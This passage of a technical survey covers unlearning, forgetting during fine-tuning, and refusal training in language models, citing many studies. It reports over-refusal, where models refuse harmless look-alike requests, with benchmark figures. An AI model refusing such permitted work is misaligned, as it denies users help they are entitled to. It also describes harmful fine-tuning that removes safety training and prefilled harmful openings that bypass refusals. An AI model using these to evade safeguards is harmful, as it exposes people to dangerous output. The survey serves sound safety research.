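With these set sizes, descent-ascent moves the weight the wrong way when between 2 and 11 forgotten examples have the feature. From 12 upward, retraining would lower the weight slightly, so descent-ascent starts in the right direction but goes much too far. From 15 upward, it has no stable solution. The researchers note that taking the descent and ascent steps in turn, as developers do in practice, adds a small correction that keeps the weight from diverging, but this doesn't fix the direction.

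Giving the ascent term a smaller weight reduces the error, but the best weight here is zero, because training on the retain set alone reaches exactly 0.606. This doesn't carry over to neural networks, which can go on fitting the examples they are meant to forget. In Bai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, a model fine-tuned only on the retained images still correctly classified 99.9% of the images it was meant to forget.

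Neural networks can also get stuck in a bad solution. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues constructed a two-weight network with 14 training points, two of which it had to forget. Retraining without those two kept the original decision boundary, which classified 11 of the remaining 12 points correctly. But the forgotten points overlapped two retained ones, so gradient ascent on them canceled out the retained pair's influence and favored a boundary that classified only 10 correctly. Fine-tuning on the retained points afterward would not necessarily restore the original boundary.

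These proofs cover very simple models, and the researchers leave open which kinds of overlap do the most harm in larger ones.

### Overlap inside language models

Comparing forget sets can't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and methods fixed and varied only the model. They trained six small language models (254 million weights each) on English Wikipedia. In five of them, biology articles could update only a small set of weights reserved for biology during part or all of training. The researchers switched these weights off on a tenth of the other articles. The longer they trained a model this way, the more distinct its internal representations of biology became from those of other subjects.

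They then made each model forget biology with three standard methods and compared the damage to other subjects at the same level of forgetting. With two of the methods, the loss on other subjects rose about a quarter as much in the models with the most separation as in the ordinary model. With the third, it rose about 1.3 times as much in the ordinary model, a difference within the margin of error. The special training may have changed more than the overlap, and the models are tiny by current standards. Still, this is the most direct evidence that overlap inside a model causes damage.

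The researchers also measured the damage to performance in medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology and were in neither the forget nor the retain set. Performance fell more in these subjects than in the retained ones.

Several methods for protecting refusal training from later fine-tuning assume that safety occupies its own region of the weights, which a developer could shield. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with about one to seven billion weights. They compared the weight changes from safety training, fine-tuning on math problems and fine-tuning on harmful answers. For each kind of training, they found the few directions that accounted for most of the change. They measured how much two sets overlapped, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical.

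The overlap between safety training and harmful fine-tuning was never the largest. It should have been if safety had its own region, because the two change the same behavior in opposite ways. The largest overlap was between the math and harmful changes in models with standard alignment training, which covers helpfulness as well as safety, and between the math and safety changes in models trained only for safety. All the overlaps were larger than expected by chance.

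The researchers also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful examples, then tried to filter out the harm. In a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, this fine-tuning raised math accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. Keeping only the part of the change that lay along the leading half of the alignment directions lowered these to 65% and 1.69, erasing most of both increases. Removing the leading alignment directions instead also reduced both, but it lowered math accuracy more than removing random directions did, without reducing harmfulness any faster.

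Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect on behavior, whether good or bad, so a defense that blocks them will block useful learning too. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), harmful fine-tuning succeeded consistently even when restricted to randomly chosen directions, so blocking a few directions also leaves many others open.

Ponkshe and colleagues used only math as the useful task in their weight comparisons, and their tests looked for linear regions, so their results don't rule out every way of separating safety from the model's other behavior. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts their finding but argues that safety and new learning can be separated if the weights are expressed in different coordinates. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) restricts fine-tuning with a projection that prevents changes in the model's internal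 response to harmful prompts. It reports a harmful-response score of 3.6%, compared with 52% without the projection, at nearly the same task accuracy. Protecting the response to particular prompts may therefore work even if safety has no region of its own.

### Narrowing what training changes

Much of the overlap comes from the training examples. A forget-set answer that gives an author's birthplace also contains words such as "was", "born" and "in", and training the model to make the whole answer less likely makes all of those words less likely. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) separated the words that carry the unwanted information from the general ones. They labeled the words either with ChatGPT or with a small language model that predicted each hidden word from its context. If the small model predicted a word correctly, they treated it as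 general.

When a model had to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, ordinary NPO reduced its usefulness score from 0.76 to 0.11, a drop of about 86%. Applying NPO only to the unwanted words still reduced the score by 74%. The model's loss on the general words rose even though training no longer targeted them, as one would expect if both kinds of word depend on the same weights.

Zhou and colleagues therefore added ordinary training on the general words. They also replaced NPO with a loss that lowers the raw score of an unwanted word instead of its probability, so raising the scores of other words does not reduce the loss. The resulting models kept over 85% of their usefulness after forgetting 1% or 5% of the authors, and 70% after forgetting 10%.

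The method did less well on news articles. Without a retain set, usefulness fell to zero, as it did with the other methods based on negative gradients. With a retain set, the model's score on questions about retained articles fell from 54.6 to 43.7. The model also kept much of the knowledge it was meant to forget, scoring 54.7 on those articles, compared with 63.7 for the original model and 31.7 for a model that had never seen them.

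*Learning What to Forget* (2026) defines a token's conflict as the retained performance that the model must lose to suppress it. Calculating this for every token would take too much computation, so the method learns which tokens to suppress during unlearning. Its proof that this finds the right tokens assumes that they can be suppressed without any loss of performance on the retain set. That assumption may fail when the target behavior is closely related to the behavior to be retained.

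Other methods select parts of the update instead of parts of the text. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) applies the forgetting update only to weights whose forget and retain gradients have the same sign. Bai and colleagues add the two gradients for each weight matrix, use a singular value decomposition to split the sum into directions, and drop the weakest 30%. A direction can be weak because the two gradients nearly cancel there. If the forget gradient has a strength of 1 along a direction and the retain gradient has −0.9, the sum is only 0.1, and moving in that direction helps one objective at the expense of the other.

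The gains were modest. On CIFAR-10, the average gap from a retrained model fell from 1.21 to 1.10 percentage points when the model forgot 10% of the images, and from 3.91 to 3.21 when it forgot half. On a harder image set, the gap fell from 7.40 to 5.35, but test accuracy dropped from 53.3% to 51.3%, further below the retrained model's 59.9%. On TOFU, adding the method to the best existing methods improved the combined score in five of six settings and slightly lowered it in the sixth.

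A developer can also exclude some retained data from the retain term. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *When Retain Constraints Conflict*, studied language models that make predictions from table rows written out as text. Every row has the same column names and similar values, so rows to forget and rows to keep can closely resemble each other even when they describe unrelated people. Their method leaves the retained rows most similar to the forget set out of the retain term. This brought models closer to ones retrained without the forget set, most clearly when overlap was high. When overlap was low, simpler methods were sometimes enough. The approach suits unlearning because retraining would also change the model's behavior on similar rows. It is less suited to tasks where the developer wants to protect those rows.

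### Why some targets are easier

Some targets are much harder to suppress than others. *TOFU* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, found that scores on the invented authors a model was meant to retain dropped sharply along with scores on those it was meant to forget. Scores on real authors also fell but stayed higher. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) measured how mixed the forget and retain sets were in a model's internal representations. Every method it tested did worse when the sets were more mixed, and most did better when the model had memorized the forget set less strongly.

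The same holds for individual facts. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that models originally recalled a fact more easily when it had many strong links to others. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, more connected facts were less likely to survive in all eight combinations of subject and model, though the correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.25). The researchers think connected facts share weights, so each ascent step on one also damages the others. Forgetting may therefore be easier when the facts in a forget set are strongly linked to each other, but more harmful when they are also linked to the retain set.

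Developers would benefit most from knowing how hard each example is to unlearn before they start, because they could then set aside the hardest examples or treat them differently. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) estimates this difficulty beforehand from the model's internal workings.

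## How training tries to hold the rest fixed

Because the target behavior shares weights with the model's other behaviors, developers usually modify training to limit unwanted changes. Most add a penalty computed on a retain set. Others restrict the direction of each weight update or train the model on text it wrote itself. Each method preserves the other behaviors only indirectly, by controlling a proxy for them.

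### Mixing in ordinary data

The oldest method mixes ordinary text into the training data, which makes the retain term a plain cross-entropy:

retain term = λ × average of [−log p(x)] over the retain set

The constant λ sets the weight of the retained-text term. This term rewards the model for predicting the retained text well, not for behaving as it did before.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a toy model made of two bell curves, one for old behavior and one for new. Training on new data alone drives the weight of the old curve to zero, even though the model could represent both curves perfectly. If a tenth of the data is old, the best-fitting model gives the old curve a weight of a tenth. A language model can use the prompt to tell which behavior fits, so it doesn't have to lose the old behavior in proportion to the mix of old and new data.

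The source of the text matters too. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Mixing in text from another model's training data caused more forgetting than mixing in nothing. They suggest this happened because the model then had two new distributions to learn. A KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated the forgetting.

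### Matching the original model's probabilities

The KL penalty compares the model with its original version at each position in the retained text:

penalty = λ × average of [sum over tokens j of p_ref(j) × log(p_ref(j) / p(j))]

A KL penalty compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, while cross-entropy uses only the token that comes next in the text. With KL, the text supplies only the contexts for the comparison and the original model supplies the target probabilities, so text that the original model didn't generate does less harm than it would with cross-entropy. If the original model did generate the text, the two penalties have the same gradient on average, but the KL gradient is less noisy.

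Even a good penalty can't add capacity that a model lacks. When Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model of 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens of mostly English text, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, whatever the value of λ. Larger models, and models that had been trained less, could learn with little forgetting.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty usually applies to the training prompts and has the two models swapped, KL(p ‖ p_ref). It therefore resists the intended change as well. With a reward r and a penalty of strength β, the best possible model satisfies

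p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

If the true answer earns +1 and the hinted answer −1, as in the hint-copying experiment, the odds of copying fall by a factor of e^(2/β). With β = 1 the factor is only 7.4, so a model that copied 99% of the time would still copy 93% of the time. A smaller β allows more correction but protects the model's other behavior less.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports this conflict in safety training with GRPO. Without a KL penalty, the models became safe but lost a good deal of general ability. With the penalty's coefficient β set to 0.1, they kept their abilities but were much less safe.

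### The coverage problem

A penalty acts only on the inputs where training computes it. Suppose one type of prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs and has two possible answers. Training flips the probability of the original answer from 99% to 1%. On those prompts, the KL divergence is

0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The model has reversed itself. But if nothing else changes, the average over all inputs is only about 0.00045 nats. The average would be the same if every answer the model gave with 99% probability slipped to 98.7%, which hardly anyone would notice.

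This calculation assumes that the retain set contains such prompts in proportion. A random retain set of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the penalty for the flip is exactly zero, and any protection must come from other prompts that depend on the same weights.

The low average divergence helps if the rare prompts are the target, because the model can flip its answers there with almost no penalty. If the developer wanted to keep the behavior on those prompts, the penalty for damaging it is just as small, and the damage is hard to see in the training statistics. The gibberish that models produced about the letters in "Challenger" was damage of this kind. Raising λ doesn't help much, since the penalty for the flip is only 0.0045 even at λ = 10. Tracking the largest divergence as well as the average would expose the flip, provided the sample includes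 one of the affected prompts.

Marek and colleagues saw no clear way to build a retain set of prompts that represent everything a chat model has learned. Instead, they gave the model only the marker that begins a document and let it write whatever came next. The samples included a medical trial, a history of Cinderella and some Python code. A KL penalty on these samples worked as well as one on real text. But the samples will contain little of any type of text that the model rarely writes. The three retention tests also did not cover conversation or refusals.

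Those omissions matter because fine-tuning harms some abilities more than others. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) tracked nine abilities while fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Most of the loss was in tasks where the model writes its own answer, such as coding, math and refusing harmful requests. Scores on multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable.

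A small sample can reveal that a model is getting worse overall, but it provides little evidence about one rare type of prompt. In the same experiments, losses in most of the nine abilities rose and fell together, and checking only three (general knowledge, math and refusals) led to the same choice of training settings as checking all nine.

### Distance in activations and weights

Other penalties measure change inside the network. One compares h(x), the activations that an input x produces, with those of the original model:

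penalty = λ × average of ‖h(x) − h_ref(x)‖² over the retain set

Another compares the weights themselves:

penalty = λ × sum over weights i of F_i × (w_i − w_i,ref)²

Setting every F_i to 1 gives plain squared distance. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, sets each F_i to the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight changes the model's outputs. If one weight has a Fisher information of 100 and another has 1, moving the first by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving the second by 1.

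A weight penalty needs no retained examples during training, but it still has the coverage problem because the Fisher information comes from a sample of inputs. For small weight changes, the penalty approximates a KL penalty on that sample. The approximation gets worse as the weights move further, and the version above also ignores interactions between weights. An activation penalty has a different weakness, which is that some large internal changes barely affect the output while some small ones affect it a lot.

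In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how well such distances predict forgetting. They trained a small network to classify images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only on telling odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Fisher-weighted distance explained 58%, squared activation distance 55%, and the sum of absolute weight changes 34%.

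Joshi and colleagues likewise found no noticeable difference in weight drift between language-model runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. These results mean that a developer can't take a small change in the weights as evidence of little damage. They don't show that distance fails as a penalty, because both experiments used it as a warning sign.

### Projecting out protected directions

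A penalty discourages harmful steps. Projection removes the harmful part of a step before the model takes it. With one retain gradient g_r, the update g becomes

g′ = g − ((g · g_r) / (g_r · g_r)) × g_r

In the two-weight example from the previous section, this subtracts 0.96 × (4, 3) from the update (3, 4), which leaves only the part of the update along the direction that barely changed the retain loss.

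The protection holds only for short steps. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, found that gradient ascent with this correction could still ruin image generators unless they tuned the learning rate carefully. They got more stable results by instead descending on the retain loss, after removing the part of that step that lay along the forget gradient. They did not test language models.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, applied projection to safety training. They chose 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, and computed a gradient on a small batch from each group. From the two gradients they built two perpendicular directions of length one, u₁ and u₂, which define the "capability subspace". They then removed both directions from every safety gradient:

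g′ = g − (g · u₁) × u₁ − (g · u₂) × u₂

They recomputed the directions every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 steps in DPO. The safety data consisted of 10,000 harmful requests with refusals. For comparison, they ran the same training without projection, averaged the trained weights with the original ones, trained a LoRA adapter, and mixed in 10,000 general examples. The table gives scores out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

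| | Resisting jailbreaks | Refusing toxic requests | Following instructions | Short factual questions | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| Safety training alone | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| With weight averaging | 73.4 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 |
| With LoRA | 100.0 | 69.9 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 64.8 |
| With general data | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
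| With projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

Projection kept nearly all of the safety gain and almost fully restored instruction following, though exam scores fell slightly. The tradeoff was larger on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Compared with training without projection, it raised instruction following from 43.3 to 57.7, still well below the original 67.3, but lowered refusals of toxic requests from 59.4 to 45.8 and jailbreak resistance from 99.9 to 94.5.

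The paper's headline average gain on Qwen, 42.7% compared with 34.0% without projection, is less informative than the individual scores. It averages relative changes over ten benchmarks, so those with low starting scores have the most influence. Most of the difference comes from the short factual questions, where the model answered 3.0% correctly instead of 0.5%. None of the ten benchmarks directly measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. The LoRA run used a learning rate 100 times higher than the others, which may explain some of the damage it did.

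Removing two directions from a space with billions of dimensions has a surprisingly large effect. In the DPO runs, the choice of reference data mattered. The model answered 1.9% of the factual questions correctly with only the helpful examples and 3.2% with only the truthful ones. But in supervised fine-tuning, a reference set of only math problems raised the same score from 0.8% to 3.4%. The projection may therefore protect something common to most ordinary answers, such as the tendency to attempt one. The directions also go out of date as the weights change. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once in a DPO run, the factual score was no better than without projection.

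Niu and colleagues project using activations instead of loss gradients. They feed 1,000 general examples through the model and record the inputs to each weight matrix as the columns of a matrix K. If a change ΔW satisfies

ΔW × K = 0

then the matrix gives the same output as before on all those inputs. To enforce this, they find the directions that the recorded inputs hardly use and keep only the part of each update that lies along them. Directions that are rare in the reference data can fall below the cutoff for protection, so the coverage problem remains.

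In one experiment, safety training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 13.8% to 0.5% on one benchmark and from 41.9% to 19.5% on another. Math and coding scores barely changed. Using more reference examples preserved more general ability but made the model less safe, because it left fewer directions free for the correction.

### Training on the model's own outputs

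Supervised fine-tuning is usually off-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers written by a person or another model. On-policy training uses answers that the model has just generated:

off-policy loss = −average of log p(y) over answers y from the training set

on-policy loss = −average of [A(y) × log p(y)] over the model's own answers y

A(y) is how far an answer's reward is above or below average. No term refers to retained inputs, so any protection for them comes from the model having to change less to reach the goal.

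Suppose a model copies the hint on 70% of questions, solves 25% in a brief style and solves 5% in a long one. Rewarding every correct answer equally can remove the copying while keeping the five-to-one ratio of brief to long solutions. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is then −ln(0.30), or 1.2 nats. Fine-tuning only on correct answers in the long style also removes the copying, but the divergence is −ln(0.05), or 3.0 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards and under simplifying assumptions, on-policy training converges to the successful model closest to the original.

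They also trained dozens of versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, with various settings. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had to lower those scores to reach similar accuracy on the new task. To find the cause, they compared on-policy and off-policy methods, each with and without negative gradients. Both on-policy methods caused little forgetting and both off-policy methods caused more, so negative gradients did not explain the difference.

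*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on exam questions, supervised fine-tuning gained 11.1 points and lost 38.5 on other tasks, while GRPO gained 14.6 and lost nothing. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most settings. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it.

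Joshi and colleagues repeated the exam-question experiment in November 2026 with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Supervised fine-tuning then matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. In a tool-use experiment, similar changes lowered the score on the new task by one point but reduced the loss on the old ones by nine points. Much of the reported difference between the two kinds of training therefore came from the settings. Developers often choose settings by performance on the new task alone, which can lead them to pick a run that scores slightly higher but causes far more forgetting.

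Their main comparison was with self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. A copy of the model that sees an example answer c acts as the teacher, and the model learns to match it without seeing the example:

loss = KL(p(y | x) ‖ p_teacher(y | x, c))

The model being trained generates the answers y. On tool use, the teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the examples.

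Self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning performed about equally well on science questions and tool use after Joshi and colleagues tuned both for gain and retention together. On bar-exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 in retention, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, which helps when a developer can't test everything that might break.

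Researchers still disagree about why on-policy training sometimes causes less forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one three-billion-weight model, reinforcement learning preserved more prior ability than supervised training despite a larger KL divergence from the original model. However, the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so this was not a clean comparison. Across the experiments in *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52.

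How well the data matches the model may matter more than where the data came from. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), examples written by a large Qwen model caused much less forgetting in a smaller Qwen model than in a Gemma model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple classifier that even correct examples can cause forgetting, because the model also learns their style.

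A developer can get some of the benefit by using the model's own outputs for the retain set alone. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks while replaying their own answers to earlier tasks. In the hardest case, a 1% replay budget cut the average loss on earlier tasks from 13.9 points to 2.3, and a 10% budget cut it to 0.7.

On-policy training doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities, though. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make a model forget how to solve some of the problems it is training on. Most of these experiments also taught a new skill, whereas suppression removes a behavior. In the safety training by Niu and colleagues, which is closer to suppression, GRPO without a KL penalty was fully on-policy and still substantially damaged general ability.

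## Refusal training and the refusal of harmless requests

Before safety training, a language model answers most harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. The chat version, which its developer had trained to refuse, gave none. Training a model to refuse is therefore fairly easy, but it is harder to limit the refusals to harmful requests.

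### How a model learns to refuse

The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning on harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with helpful answers:

loss = −average of log p(refusal | harmful prompt) − average of log p(helpful answer | harmless prompt)

This is the common two-part objective, without a negative gradient.

The second stage compares or scores whole answers. In preference training such as DPO, the preferred answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal and the rejected answer is a harmful reply, while the preferred answer to a harmless prompt is a helpful one. Razin and colleagues found that poorly chosen pairs of answers can make refusals rarer. In reinforcement learning, the scoring rule rewards refusing harmful prompts and helping with the others. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a score for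 how helpful the answer is with a score for whether it avoids refusing.

Developers can also train a model to reason about written rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its o3 model. The developers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt, record a model's reasoning and answer, and discard unsafe answers. They then fine-tune on the rest with the policy text deleted from the prompt, so the model has to recall the rules.

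All these procedures teach a model to separate requests it should answer from requests it should refuse, and it can't do this by subject or vocabulary alone. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives the example of someone who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Sometimes the model treats two requests for the same information differently. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same details of a circuit that ignites pyrotechnics. It fully answered the one worded like an engineering problem and refused the other outright, though its wording was only slightly more suspicious. The model had learned to judge requests by their apparent intent, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the answer would be.

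### Why much of the change sits in the first few tokens

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

p(harmful answer) = p(opening) × p(rest of the answer | opening)

Suppose a model begins to comply with 70% of harmful requests, and 95% of those responses go on to give a harmful answer. Reducing the 70% to 1% lowers the overall rate of harmful answers from 66.5% to just under 1%, even if the 95% doesn't change.

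This shortcut exists because pretrained models can already continue a refusal when given its first words. When Qi and colleagues began the pretrained model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any training. Refusal training therefore only has to make such an opening likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat started its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions.

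Qi and colleagues measured where training had changed the model by computing the KL divergence between the chat and pretrained models at each token of a set of harmful answers. In both Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content for 42.1% of the instructions.

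Qi and colleagues point out that neither training stage does much to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the people who write example answers don't start a harmful one and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal produces almost no harmful beginnings, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients. Once a refusal has begun, the pretrained model already predicts much of the rest. Gradients that raise a token's probability are weak when the token is already likely, so they are strongest on the opening. Their proof assumes that the model is almost certain of the later tokens. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the exact next token rose sharply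 after the opening but settled at around one half. The later gradients should therefore be weaker but not zero, although some of the remaining uncertainty is only about wording.

More recent measurements suggest that the depth of the change depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall, and 2.7 times as strongly between token positions 20 and 100. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the change near the start but replaces the stock opening with a written assessment of the request and an explicit decision. The divergence peaks around the decision instead of the first tokens.

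Refusal also seems to depend on a small share of a model's components, according to several studies reviewed in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026). This fits the idea that training adds a fairly simple switch and leaves the model's abilities intact. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that these results come from particular model families and do not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

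### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Over-refusal is a form of spillover. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, show how it can arise even when every training example has the right answer. For a harmless prompt x that resembles a harmful one, take the gap

gap = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

A training step of size s on harmful prompts, with gradient g_h, changes the gap by approximately

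change in gap = s × (g_h · g_refuse − g_h · g_help)

where g_refuse and g_help are the loss gradients for refusing x and for answering it. The gap widens if learning to refuse harmful prompts has more in common with refusing x than with answering it. That was the case in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Refusals repeat much the same words, so the gradients from different harmful prompts point in similar directions and add up. The gradients from harmless prompts vary more.

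The model still partly distinguished harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes. When Chen and colleagues plotted its internal representations, the two kinds of prompt were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 and overlapped more in later layers. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences, so the overlap may be smaller than it appears.

*UpSafe°C* (2025) measured how ordinary safety fine-tuning affected a model's refusal of harmless prompts. The share refused outright rose from 26.2% to 39.9% on a hard set from the benchmark OR-Bench, and from 2.9% to 12.2% on another benchmark.

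### Measuring over-refusal

Ordinary capability tests can miss this damage because few of their questions sound dangerous. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defenses on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. With two existing defenses, the models refused fewer than 1% of questions on science, math and coding. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the same defenses raised the refusal rate by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points.

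The result also depends on what counts as a refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a model to classify each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and counts both kinds of refusal as errors. In *UpSafe°C*, counting partial refusals removes most of the proposed method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. The method fully refused 30.1% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 39.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, but the figures are 39.8% and 40.9% when partial refusals are included. Partial refusals may still be useful, since half of them were longer than 2,200 characters, while the typical full refusal had 48.

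Current models do much better on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks to six models and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated. Those sets are now of little use for comparing leading models, and a good score on them is weak evidence of how a model will handle harder or more specialized requests.

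### Trading one error for the other

A simple example shows why stricter refusals tend to catch more harmless requests. Suppose a language model gives each request an internal danger score and refuses those above some threshold. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless look-alikes. With the threshold at 1, the model refuses 84% of the harmful requests and 16% of the look-alikes. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises these rates to 98% and 50%. But if better training moves the center of the harmful curve to 4, a threshold of 2 lets the model refuse 98% of the harmful requests and 2% of the look-alikes.

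Small differences in the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests matter because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, a thousand of them harmful. If the model refuses 99% of the harmful requests instead of 98%, it gives ten fewer harmful answers. If the same change raises refusals of harmless requests from 0.1% to 0.2%, the model refuses about a thousand more of them.

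According to the *System Card* (2025) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the model responded safely to 99.78% of harmful requests and refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of such harmless requests.

Newer models differ in how well they refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes few refusals of harmless requests but somewhat more undesirable responses to harmful ones than other recent Claude models. Claude Opus 5 did well on both kinds of request, and Anthropic reports that its over-refusal rate was among the lowest of any recent model.

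*BioFirewall* (2026), an outside test, asked Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards and found that their refusal rates varied widely. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the harmless ones. Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins (76.4%) but far fewer harmless sequences (6.6%). Haiku 4.5 refused essentially none of either. Screening is itself protective, so it's not obvious that a model should refuse even the toxins. Still, the results show that a model can refuse dangerous material at a high rate without refusing similar harmless material at a high rate.

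### Training on both sides of the boundary

The most direct remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, paired with helpful answers, so that the model learns what not to refuse. Chen and colleagues did this with just 500 examples, of which 200 were harmful, 200 plainly harmless and 100 harmless but likely to trigger a refusal. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused many harmless prompts before this training. The first two columns show the percentage of harmless prompts it answered, and the other two show its safety score and its accuracy on exam questions.

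| | Hard OR-Bench | OKTest | Safety | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5 | 76.0 | 96 | 46.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 92.3 | 96 | 47.0 |
| Contrastive refinement | 73.0 | 92.0 | 94 | 44.1 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 77.0 | 97.0 | 96 | 46.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a stage before safety training, called contrastive refinement, that teaches the model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes. This helped on one benchmark, but the model lost some general knowledge. Chen and colleagues combine a similar contrast with projection, removing the ten dominant directions of the harmful prompts' gradients from the look-alikes' gradients. They leave the harmful prompts' gradients unchanged to avoid weakening necessary refusals.

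Some look-alikes in the training set came from OR-Bench, although the test prompts were different. OKTest is better evidence of generalization because none of the training prompts came from it. The examples alone were also less reliable on Gemma-7B, where ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of prompts the model answered from 69.8% to 80.9% on XSTest but lowered it from 62.3% to 58.1% on the hard OR-Bench set. Like any retain set, look-alikes mainly preserve the model's behavior on the kinds of request they contain.

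### Recovering partway through an answer

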